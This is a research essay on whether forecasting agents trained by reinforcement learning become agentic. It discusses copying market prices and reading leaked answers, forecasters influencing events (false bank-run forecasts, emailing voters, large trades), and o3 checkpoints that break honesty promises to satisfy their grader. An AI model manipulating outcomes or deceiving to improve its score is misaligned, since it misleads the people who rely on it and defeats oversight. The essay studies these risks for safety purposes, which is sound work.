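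The developer of the DeepSeek V3.1 agent found that training on the prices of heavily traded questions quickly improved its forecasts on similar questions, but the improvement carried over poorly to others. The developer suspects that because popular questions attract a lot of commentary, the model learns to find a good forecast online instead of working one out, which doesn't help when nobody has written about the question.

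### Cheating, or using the best evidence?

A market price is legitimate evidence. An ideal forecaster would use it, and by Good's theorem, seeing it could not worsen the forecaster's expected performance. Human experts use prices too. The superforecasters on ForecastBench had them for every market question, and one noted that a price of 36% seemed about right. Depending on prices is a problem when testing whether a system can forecast without them, but that test concerns the system's skill rather than its goals.

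Models also use prices less than a determined score-maximizer would. With prices available, the trained Qwen model scored about 0.21 (lower is better), while copying them would have scored 0.189. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports the same pattern on ForecastBench, which runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better, the typical score rose from 51.5 without the price to 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

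The ForecastBench models hadn't been trained on this reward, so their behaviour doesn't show what such training might produce. The trained Qwen model is more informative. It ignored the price tools on the Iran question, but its average gain of 0.04 when they were available implies that it used them on many other questions. The untrained model gained about as much, so the tendency to look up prices probably existed before the training, which took place with the tools hidden.

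Copying is also hard to infer from the forecasts alone, because two good forecasters with the same evidence will often agree. Some anonymous entries on ForecastBench are within half a percentage point of the market price on more than half of their forecasts. Dominus points out that this shows only that the forecasts resemble the price, because the benchmark doesn't publish what those systems saw or how they used it.

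Leaked answers should be judged differently, because pages that reveal the outcome don't exist when a model makes a real forecast. Reading one defeats the purpose of the exercise, but a model can do so without intending to cheat. When ordinary searches return the answer for 41% of questions, a model can earn reward just by reading what it finds. Training can then reinforce queries that happened to find leaks, even if the model never represents the pages as leaks.

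The behaviour would be better evidence of agency if the agent took extra steps, such as trying copies of a site after the filter blocked the original, phrasing its queries to bring up later articles, or reasoning from the fact that it was in a test. On the Iran question, Afifi and colleagues' agent did none of these things and went on to an ordinary search after each blocked page.

Researchers could look for such behaviour by planting leaked pages in a fixed archive where only odd queries would find them, such as a search for reactions to an event that hasn't happened yet. They could train one copy of a model with those pages and another without them to see whether the first learned to look for leaks. They could then remove the pages, or forbid their use, and see whether the odd queries stopped. A model with a fixed habit would keep making them for a while, whereas one pursuing the score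 would drop them and try something else.

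## Could a forecaster score better by influencing the event?

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. The best report is 0.5, with an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster could raise the chance to 95% and then reported 0.95, its expected score would be 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Both reports are honest, but the second scores better because the event has become easier to predict. The forecaster would gain just as much by lowering the chance to 5% and reporting 0.05.

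For any given probability q of an event, a proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting q, but it doesn't stop the forecaster from changing q. John McCarthy explicitly assumed in his 1956 paper on such rules that the forecaster can't influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

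Ye and colleagues also assume that the probability distribution of the outcome doesn't depend on the forecasting policy. They need this assumption to prove that an agent's shortfall is the sum of its information gap and its reporting gap, and the result fails without it. On the toss-up above, their ideal forecaster has an expected score of 0.25, and an agent that made the event 95% likely would beat it by 0.2025. The two gaps would then have to add up to a negative number, but neither can be negative.

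### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster might influence an event through some separate action, or just by publishing its forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts an early debate about publication. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s that if the probability of an event varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, must equal the probability it brings about.

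Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought the subject into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction, which covers any case where making a prediction can change reality. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, applied it to probability forecasts. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports p, the probability of a run becomes

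f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Putting these and one other report into the Brier score gives:

| Report | Probability of a run after the report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The best possible score comes from announcing that a run is certain, which is false and very likely to ruin the bank.

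A false report can also score better than an honest one when the forecast has only a weak effect on the event. Suppose the event's probability is 0.16 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, so raising the forecast by ten points raises the probability by two. The only honest report is 0.2, with an expected score of 0.16. A report of 0.1 lowers the probability to 0.18 and has a better expected score, 0.154. The report is eight points too low, but this inaccuracy worsens the score by less than the event's greater predictability improves it.

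Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions and leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. They also show that, with the Brier score and a yes-or-no question, this report's error is at most the strength of the forecast's effect times the report's distance from 0.5. In the example, this limit is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which equals the eight-point error. In their simulations of 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring report differed from the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as a straight-line distance.

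Even an honest forecast could still cause harm. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, regardless of how the predictions influence them, but shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the bank example, a forecast of 0.9 is as accurate as a forecast of 0.1.

A forecaster can also settle on the harmful forecast without trying to improve its score. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly resets its forecast to the observed frequency of runs. If it starts at 0.7, it will observe a frequency of 0.718, report that next time, and climb to 0.9. If it starts at 0.5, it will fall to 0.1. Perdomo and colleagues call the forecasts where this process stops performatively stable, and the forecast that scores best after its own effects performatively optimal. Oesterheld and colleagues consider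 it safer for a system to find stable points, because such a system doesn't choose among them to improve its score.

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, by Demski, describes an imaginary machine that predicts everything from the weather to politics, and AI safety researchers often use it to discuss such loops. If a person asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer, their behavior becomes more regular. The next predictions then fit it better, and the person follows them even more closely. The machine has made the person more predictable, but it doesn't need to have had that goal.

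### What replayed and live training reward

In a replayed environment, the event has already happened when the rollout begins. If an agent finds the same evidence and reports the same probability in two rollouts, it earns the same reward in both, even if it also tried to influence the event in one of them. The attempt may lower the reward by using up a turn. AlphaBet's stored archive also keeps its agent from changing the evidence. The assumption in Ye and colleagues' proof holds here because of how they built the environment.

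In a live environment such as FutureWorld, the outcome doesn't exist yet, so influence could earn something if the agent had an action that worked. The following case is an illustration of the arithmetic, not a finding. Two rollouts forecast the same toss-up. One takes an action that makes the event 95% likely and reports 0.95, and the other doesn't act and reports 0.5. With one minus the Brier score as the reward:

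| | Event happens (95%) | Event doesn't happen (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for acting and reporting 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.098 | 0.953 |
| Reward for reporting 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| First rollout's reward minus group average | +0.124 | −0.326 | +0.101 |

GRPO would therefore make the action more likely over many such questions. As with searching, training can reinforce the action without the model having planned it, as long as the model happens to take it often enough.

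But this advantage comes from using information about the action in the forecast, rather than from the action itself. A real event has only one outcome, so the action changes the result for both rollouts. If the second rollout had also guessed 0.95, neither would have had an advantage. If the first had acted but still reported 0.5, it would have scored no better than the second.

The incentive therefore shrinks as more rollouts influence the event. Suppose there are four rollouts per question, as in FutureWorld, each acts half the time, and one action is enough to make the event 95% likely. If a rollout doesn't act, there is a 7/8 chance that at least one of the others did. Its best report is 0.5 + 0.45 × 7/8, or about 0.89, and its expected Brier score is 0.095. A rollout that acts still has an expected score of 0.0475, so the benefit of acting falls from 0.20 to under 0.05, and it would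 be zero if all the others always acted.

Influencing the event through the published number works even less well. Take the event whose probability is 0.16 + 0.2p, and suppose the trainers publish one rollout's report of 0.1 while another rollout reports 0.2. The event then has a probability of 0.18, so the published report has an expected score of 0.154 and the unpublished one 0.148, where lower is better. Publishing the false number improved both scores, but it helped the rollout that reported 0.2 more, so GRPO would push the model away from the false number.

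This qualifies a warning from Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. They point out that policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO, would optimize the whole expected score, including the part that depends on the forecast's effect. A method that compared each forecast's score with the average on earlier questions would do this, because 0.154 beats the 0.16 that an honest forecaster could expect. Comparing several rollouts on one shared outcome removes much of this incentive, at least when their reports are close together, but it doesn't remove the incentive to act in secret and then report accordingly.

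Neither effect is likely to arise in FutureWorld as Han and colleagues describe it. The system stores each forecast until the outcome arrives, and the only tool they name is a simple interface to Google search. If influence did occur, their measures of accuracy and calibration wouldn't reveal it, because a forecaster that made events more predictable would look like one that had improved at predicting them.

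### When selection rewards what training ignores

When developers compare finished versions of a model and keep the best, they can reward influencing events even if the training of each version doesn't. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using systems much simpler than language models. They call it auto-induced distributional shift when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive.

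In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero on the next step. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step, but it removes the first number's variance from the expected error on the next. If that variance is above 0.25, a program that minimized its long-run error would predict above 0.5 for the second number every time.

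Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never predicted above 0.5, because each update is based only on the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the surviving programs often predicted above 0.5. The error measure had not changed, but copies that had made their own numbers easier to predict now outcompeted the rest.

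In their second test, an agent meant to maximize only its immediate reward plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it one point in the next round, so it should defect. Population-based training again produced agents that often cooperated. More surprisingly, so did Q-learning, a standard method that involves no population. In three of five runs, it learned to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time. This happens because an agent that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate in the rounds when it is rewarded for having cooperated before, and the algorithm credits that reward to the current move.

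Forecasting teams usually score each question separately, but this may not stop an agent from learning to make later questions easier. The Q-learning result shows that correlation between successive steps can be enough to produce far-sighted behavior, even when the objective is short-sighted.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that when one learner manipulates its environment, a different learner gets the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly normal levels in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population.

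It did not work in their simulation of a news site, where a program predicted which article a visitor would click. Showing an article made visitors more interested in its topic, and visitors who disliked the top story came back less often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster and also changed visitors' interests and the mix of visitors faster. The extra change appeared only among programs that were over 60% accurate. The researchers had built the influence into the simulation, so the result is evidence about the effect of selection, not about real news sites.

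Selection among forecasting models looks mostly safe by this standard. Ye and colleagues chose between versions of AlphaBet using events that had already resolved, which no version could have influenced. If a company ran several forecasters for different clients and kept the one with the best live record, its selection process would be closer to population-based training. Each forecaster would have its own events, so one that made its events more predictable would improve only its own record.

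### What could a forecaster's actions change?

Search queries are the only means of influence that all in-loop training gives a forecaster, and they have no effect on most events, such as how hot it gets in Dallas. The exceptions are questions about the web itself, such as how many people will search for a name or view a page. FutureWorld's 2,000 rollouts a day are far too few to noticeably change Google's search totals, but they could conceivably make a noticeable difference to an obscure page's view count.

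Published forecasts can have more influence on events. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites models of stock prices, which inform the trades that set those prices, and the property site Zillow, whose price predictions affect what houses sell for. AI forecasters don't yet have Zillow's influence, but they are now accurate enough to give people a reason to act on their published forecasts.

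Publishing a forecast often makes it less accurate. Drivers avoid a road when they hear that it will be congested, and a government that reads a forecast of rising infections may prevent the rise. A forecaster trained on a replayed environment is poorly prepared for this, because nobody had read its forecasts when the training outcomes occurred. Its accuracy may fall if people start to rely on its warnings. To recover, it would have to learn to predict how readers respond to its forecasts, which is much of what it would need to know to influence them.

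Posting or sending messages would give the agent a far stronger way to influence events, because it could address the person who decides. Han and colleagues' benchmark includes the question of which words from a list Google will say on its next earnings call. A single speaker could settle the question for a listed word by saying it. The two-rollout example would apply to an agent with a working email account and a reward for accuracy if some of its messages succeeded and it forecast accordingly.

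Trading would matter most on questions about prices, because a large order in a thinly traded market can move the price being forecast. Treutlein and Hudson show that a market of many small traders, each scored on its own forecast, settles close to a fixed point, because no trader can gain much by moving the overall forecast. This does not protect against one large trader. Trading also brings in profit, which, unlike a Brier score, has no upper limit.

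### Can trainers remove the incentive?

The most direct remedy is to score a forecast only when it had no chance to affect the event. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this in 2017 for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. For example, a newspaper could withhold one forecast in ten at random, score the AI only on those, and publish the rest unscored. Because nobody reads the scored forecasts before the outcome is known, the AI can't improve its score by frightening depositors.

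The drawback is that the forecasts describe a world in which nobody has read them. Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. The oracle reports 0.2, the newspaper prints it, and by the formula above the chance falls to 15.8%. The remedy also addresses only influence through the forecast itself. An agent that sent emails during its research could still affect the event, even if nobody read its forecast.

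A replayed environment achieves much the same thing more easily, because the forecasts played no part in producing its outcomes. It goes further by also preventing actions taken during research from affecting those outcomes.

Boeken and colleagues suggest asking for conditional forecasts. For example, a government might impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a wave of infections is above 50%. If distancing always prevents the wave, and the wave always comes without it, no single forecast can be right, because the wave never comes after a forecast above 50% and always comes after any other forecast. But the pair of forecasts "100% without distancing, 0% with it" is correct whatever the government does.

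Ordinary scoring rules don't reliably reward correct conditional forecasts. Suppose a funder will choose whichever of two projects has the better forecast. Project A would have a 50% chance of success and project B a 20% chance. An honest forecaster leads the funder to choose A and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 10% chance, the funder chooses B and the expected score improves to 0.16. The false claim about A isn't penalized, because A never goes ahead and its forecast is never scored.

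Boeken and colleagues propose two fixes. The first ties the forecaster's score to how well the decision turns out, so that the forecaster has the same interests as the funder. The second scores only the distance between the forecast p and the true probability q. For the Brier score, this means keeping (p − q)² and dropping q(1 − q), the term that influencing the event can reduce. This requires an unbiased estimate of (p − q)². If the same situation could play out twice, independently and under the same forecast, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) would be such an estimate. Elections and negotiations happen once, so the second fix is of little use for most questions that forecasting agents answer.

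Changing the scoring rule offers only limited help. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, some rule can make the best report arbitrarily close to honest, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the rule must penalize mistakes exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which would be a poor way to train a model. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds a simple class of rules that deters manipulation in a model that includes audits, so someone has to check on the forecaster as well as score it.

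### Would a forecaster trained on past events try to influence new ones?

Most forecasting agents so far were trained on replayed questions, where influencing the event never improved the score. In Treutlein and Hudson's optimistic reading, a model trained on historical data may learn how the world works and learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs, yet never learn to optimize outcomes, because doing so brings no advantage on data it can't affect. These agents have also never had an action that changed an event, so training could not reinforce such actions.

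A commenter on the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* adds that training would work against one form of influence. If part of a model started making worse predictions now to set up easier ones later, training would remove it because of the immediate errors. The argument is sound for a pure predictor, but it covers only influence that reduces accuracy in the short run. If an agent sends an email to influence an event and then forecasts the event honestly, it makes no error for training to correct.

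On the pessimistic reading, a model's inability to influence events during training shows little about what it learned. On resolved questions, a model can score well only by reporting what the evidence supports. A model that simply does this and one that pursues a good score by any available means would therefore behave alike and earn the same reward. They would differ only after deployment, when other means became available. Treutlein and Hudson accept this point, noting that a trained model may optimize a different objective on new predictions even if training set the right incentives. The discussion in *Partial Agency* describes a similar case, a model that gives short-sighted answers in training while holding less short-sighted values. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, lists the possibility that a predictive model is really a deceptive agent among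 the main risks of relying on one.

A model might make self-fulfilling forecasts without recognizing its own role. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* suggests that the model could do so just by believing that extremely accurate predictors exist. If it expects one of them to publish a forecast, it may predict how people will respond to it, and its own forecast then becomes the one they respond to.

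To influence an event deliberately, a deployed forecaster would need a way to affect it, some understanding that doing so could change the outcome, and a tendency to do it for the sake of the score. Language models already have the understanding, since their training text contains many examples of forecasts that moved markets and messages that changed people's minds. It is doubtful that they have the tendency. The agent that Afifi and colleagues trained didn't fully exploit even the market prices it was allowed to look up, and such an agent seems unlikely to seek out and persuade someone who could change the outcome. However, this is only one model, and its training gave it no practice in using prices to earn reward.

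*How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes a prediction that refuted itself in a society of language-model agents. Finding out what a forecaster learns from a reward for accuracy would take a training experiment, but a simulated town would be enough. Language models could play the council members, and the forecaster would read the town's newspapers, predict the members' votes, and have a tool for writing to them. One copy of the forecaster would train in towns where its letters arrive before the vote. Another would train in towns where the votes are already on record, so its letters change nothing. Both copies and the untrained model would then move to a new town where letters can influence the vote.

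The positions argued in the letters would help show why the model wrote them. A model writing to improve its Brier score would argue for whichever result was already more likely, even if that meant supporting a measure one day and opposing a similar one the next. It would then raise its stated confidence to match. If the letters instead reflected opinions about local politics, they would argue for the same policies whatever the odds. If the copy trained on recorded votes tried to improve its score this way more than the untrained model did, training on past events would have taught it to seek influence, even though influence had never earned it a reward.

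## Do the habits learned in forecasting carry over to other tasks?

Suppose a forecasting agent is asked to check an article for errors. If it looks up more sources than it did before its forecasting training, a research habit has carried over, but the agent is still doing what it was asked to do. Now suppose it also has access to a forecast that it submitted last week and may still revise. If it left the article half-checked to improve that forecast, a goal would have carried over, because the agent would be pursuing forecast accuracy without being asked.

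There is no known published test of this second possibility in a model trained to forecast, or of whether such models resist being shut down, collect resources they don't need, or deceive people more than they did before. Afifi and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Han and colleagues tested their models only on forecasting. Chandak and colleagues added only benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

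### Calibration, formats and live tools

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster, without giving it articles to read, on questions from SimpleQA and from two tests of academic reasoning, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Its stated confidence matched its accuracy better on all three than it had before the forecasting training. These questions have fixed answers, so the model had learned something about judging its own knowledge as well as about predicting the future. Chandak and colleagues suggest using the stated confidence to reduce made-up answers, for example by replacing any answer with a confidence below 10% with "I do not know".

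Rewarding accuracy evidently doesn't always make a model more persistent. When Chandak and colleagues trained a version on the Brier score alone, it learned to give up, answering "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. In their form of the score, an answer with zero confidence always scores zero, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated at 10% confidence, gains only 0.01 on average. Adding the bonus for naming the right outcome cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

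Skill also carries over between question formats, though not reliably. Han and colleagues trained their three models only on yes-or-no questions, then tested them for five days on a mix that included multiple-choice questions with up to 26 options and numerical questions, such as the price of hogs in China. All three improved, but the test had at most 50 questions a day, and some of the gain may have come from the models producing a usable answer more often. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on open-ended questions did not improve a model's answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they had to include both kinds in training.

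The DeepSeek V3.1 agent, which trained on dated copies of the web, forecast better with live tools than with the restricted tools it had trained on.

These results all show better forecasting or better calibration. Training a model with OpenForecaster's method led it to use tools less when it was later given them, which is the clearest case of a research habit carrying over to a new setting.

### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

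The closest evidence about goals comes from models trained mainly on other tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this. For example, a forecasting model can search well without considering its score.

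A model that wants a good grade and a model that wants to do what its developers intend will usually behave alike, because the grader usually rewards the intended behaviour. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. They broke it this often:

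| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The model's beliefs about its grader had a far larger effect late in training than early on. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests of trivial preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, their effect changed comparatively little during training.

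Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to produce more reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps in many different environments. This argument applies only partly to forecasters. A forecaster trained only on outcomes has one kind of task and one scoring formula, so it has little to work out.

The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to propose that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more diverse. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diversity it needs to become dominant. In the model, each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the required diversity by roughly the same factor. Forecasting questions range from elections to the weather, but the tools, the form of the answer and the scoring rule hardly change. If variety in the tools, answers and scoring is what matters, training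 on forecasting is unlikely to produce reward-seeking. But this is a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it on forecasters.

DeepForecaster and Mantic's agent can both earn reward by matching other models' judgments, so learning to predict those judgments could raise their reward. Reward-seeking therefore seems more likely in them than in AlphaBet, whose forecasting score depends only on the outcome.

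A forecaster trained on leaked answers might also pick up a tendency to exploit loopholes. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four environments with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The parallel with forecasting is loose, because that model was trained specifically to cheat, while a forecaster may come across a leaked answer in an ordinary search.

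### Can a narrow reward have broad effects?

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximize its own payoff in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. After the training, the model was consistently more selfish than before on unrelated tests, including a narcissism questionnaire and the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another.

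The training task rewarded taking advantage of someone, so the model may have generalized from selfish moves to a selfish character. Forecasting has no opponent and an accurate probability harms nobody, so there is no obvious reason why it should teach selfishness. But the experiment does give a more general reason to doubt that a model trained on one harmless-looking game will change only in how it plays that game. If forecasting has a comparable side effect, the calibration results suggest that the model may state its beliefs more cautiously.

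Researchers are also trying to predict which traits will spread during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how a trait's average level changes under selection. In small language models, the equation closely tracked how common a trait became. A trait could spread without being rewarded itself if it occurred more often in responses that received high reward for some other reason.

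The idealized update from the proof about stopping, which multiplies an option's probability by exp(ηR), shows how this works. Here R is the rollout's reward and η is a small step size. If a share s of the rollouts on a question display a trait, one update changes that share by approximately

η × s(1 − s) × (R₁ − R₀)

R₁ is the average reward of the rollouts with the trait, and R₀ is that of the rest. Suppose 10% of rollouts reread the question's rules before answering, and that these average a reward of 0.80 while the others average 0.75. The change is η × 0.09 × 0.05, or 0.0045η. If half the rollouts had the trait, the change would be 0.0125η, nearly three times as large. If none had it, the change would be zero however useful the trait was, which is also what the experiments found.

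If a forecaster never tries to gain resources during training, the algorithm therefore can't reinforce such attempts. If reasoning about the grader leads to the same forecasts as ordinary reasoning, R₁ equals R₀ and training doesn't favour it either. But the equation only describes how a trait changes on the training tasks. Jiao and colleagues' model never played the Dictator Game in training, yet training changed how it played, because the same weights produce its behaviour on every task.

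Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait and not only its symptoms. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it on several training pipelines. A forecasting team could use it to find out why a trait such as persistence after a blocked page becomes more common, but would need a separate test to find out whether the model shows the same persistence when checking an article.

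### Agency that was there before

If today's forecasting agents showed signs of agency, it would be hard to trace them to forecasting training. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet from GLM-4.5-Air, which belongs to a family of models that its technical paper calls "agentic". Both GLM-4.5-Air and the base model used by Afifi and colleagues already used search tools freely before any forecasting training. A base model can also already be reward-seeking. Mantic's March forecaster started from gpt-oss-120b, and the unmodified version of that model shifted its behaviour by 33 points. If the forecaster shifted by the same amount in the same test, its forecasting training would not have added to that shift.

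Some of the training is also very light. Afifi and colleagues made 33 updates to a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that are trained while the original ones stay fixed. This was enough to teach the model to submit its forecasts on time, but it is a short time in which to form a new goal. In the o3 results, the early checkpoint looked much less reward-seeking than the late one, so a reassuring test after 33 updates would be weak evidence about a longer run.

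Greater competence can also look like stronger motivation. If Afifi and colleagues' trained model also finished more of its work on other tasks, it would score higher on a test that measured goal-directedness by counting completed tasks, but it might only have learned not to run out of turns.

One way to avoid the first problem is to start from a model with no earlier reinforcement learning. Chandak and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one experiment for this reason, and training raised its accuracy by 25 percentage points. But such a small, old model may do badly on tests of agency simply because it can't carry out long tasks.

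### One model, trained four ways

A better test would take a single base model and compare four versions of it:

| Version | Searches during training? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | None |
| Frozen-context forecaster | No | Accuracy of the forecast |
| In-loop forecaster | Yes | Accuracy of the forecast |
| Question-answering agent | Yes | Correct factual answer |

Ye and colleagues already have the first three versions for GLM-4.5-Air, but they trained the two forecasters on different questions with different rewards. A controlled comparison would use the same questions and reward for both forecasters, and the same number of rollouts for all three trained versions. If both versions that searched in training became more agentic but the frozen-context forecaster didn't, learning to use tools would be the likely cause. If both forecasters became more agentic but the question-answering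 agent didn't, that would point to the forecasting reward.

Question-answering agents are relevant here because training a model to search may change how it searches less than expected. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) examines agents that learned to answer factual questions by searching, some of which gained up to 32 points in accuracy. The method splits an agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing queries, and extracting the final answer. It tests all 16 ways of assigning these roles to the trained and untrained models. Each role's credit is the average improvement from switching that role to the trained model, taken over every order in which the four roles could be switched.

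Writing queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain in larger models and in models that already gave well-formed answers. AlphaBet's results look similar, since better evidence explained only a small part of its improvement. Running Selvendran's method on a forecaster would show whether training changed its decisions about when to search. Those decisions are closer to what people mean by agency than the wording of a query is.

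All four versions would then do tasks unrelated to forecasting. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, an interim research report, describes one candidate, a negotiation in which the model has a budget and tries to buy items for less than they are worth. This measures how well a model pursues a goal it is given. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues measure an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time, which is closer to the present question. The article-checking job could be run in the same way, as a long session in which the old forecast stays available.

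The results need a measure that separates a goal from a habit. One approach is to ask how much better an observer can predict the model's choices by assuming that it has the goal. Suppose the model repeatedly chooses between two actions, only one of which would improve the forecast, and picks that one a fraction a of the time, where a is at least one half. An observer who ignores the goal gives each action a probability of one half. One who takes the goal into account can give the helpful action a probability of a, which improves the average log score by

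ln 2 + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

This rises from zero when a is 0.5 to 0.19 when a is 0.8, and to 0.69 when the model always picks the helpful action. Matt MacDermott and colleagues develop this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

The measure is informative only if the situations vary. A model that always picks the first action on the list would score 0.69 if the helpful action always came first, but zero if it came first only half the time. The test should also include forecasts that no new evidence could improve. A model that revised those just as often would be revising out of habit rather than to be accurate. The measure has to be calculated separately for each goal, because a model that only checked the article, as its user wanted, would also be highly goal-directed.

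A version of Højmark and colleagues' method would help to distinguish whether a forecaster aims to be accurate or to score well. One copy of the forecaster could read documents saying that its grader rewards agreement with the market price, and another could read documents saying that the grader rewards accuracy. A user would then ask each copy for its own independent estimates. The closer the first copy's estimates were to the market price, compared with the second's, the more it would be aiming to score well. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, since some models detect that this is a test and give whichever answer they predict will look good.

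This would take a fair amount of data. If the untrained model abandoned the article for the forecast in 5% of sessions and a trained one did so in 10%, each would need about 430 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each kind of training would also need several separate runs, because two runs of the same method can produce different models. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared more than 100 sequences of training and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. A forecasting study could start much smaller, testing checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of each run to see whether any difference was still growing when training stopped.

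## What limits a forecaster's agency in practice: the reward, the tools or the training setup?

The developer of the DeepSeek V3.1 agent thinks it is safer to train models to forecast than to act. In the developer's view, companies turned language models into agents partly because they had no good reward for better answers. They could reward agreement with experts or answers that users liked, but neither is the same as truth. The outcome of an event is a better signal. The developer thinks a strongly superhuman forecaster that only returned probabilities could solve most of humanity's problems, perhaps more slowly than an AI that acts, but with less risk of killing everyone. The model would have to be air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) and able only to read until it gives its final answer.

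In the developer's own results, the agent forecast better with live web tools than with the air-gapped, dated copies it had trained on. It was not air-gapped when it entered the Metaculus tournaments, but the live tools were simple counterparts of the training tools, so it could still do little except read.

The proposal is weaker for advice than for forecasts of events. The developer suggests rewarding a model for predicting what a user would be happy with after following its advice, and has already trained on questions like "If I do X, will I regret it?" The answer to such a question changes what the user does, so the reward can depend on the answer's effects. Advice that made the user easier to please could score as well as good advice. An air gap also doesn't limit the forecaster's owner. Harford finds very accurate forecasts from systems that powerful companies control "not wholly reassuring",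 and quotes Carissa Véliz's remark that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there.

### Will passive systems lose to active ones?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues that such restrictions will not last. A tool AI gives answers and leaves people to act on them, while an agent AI acts for itself. The essay argues that competitors will remove human approval because, if it takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. It also argues that a system that chooses what to read, how long to compute and which examples to learn from should learn more than one that can't make those choices. Finally, it gives a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when acting is useless will do at least as well as a tool, since the agent can always decline to act.

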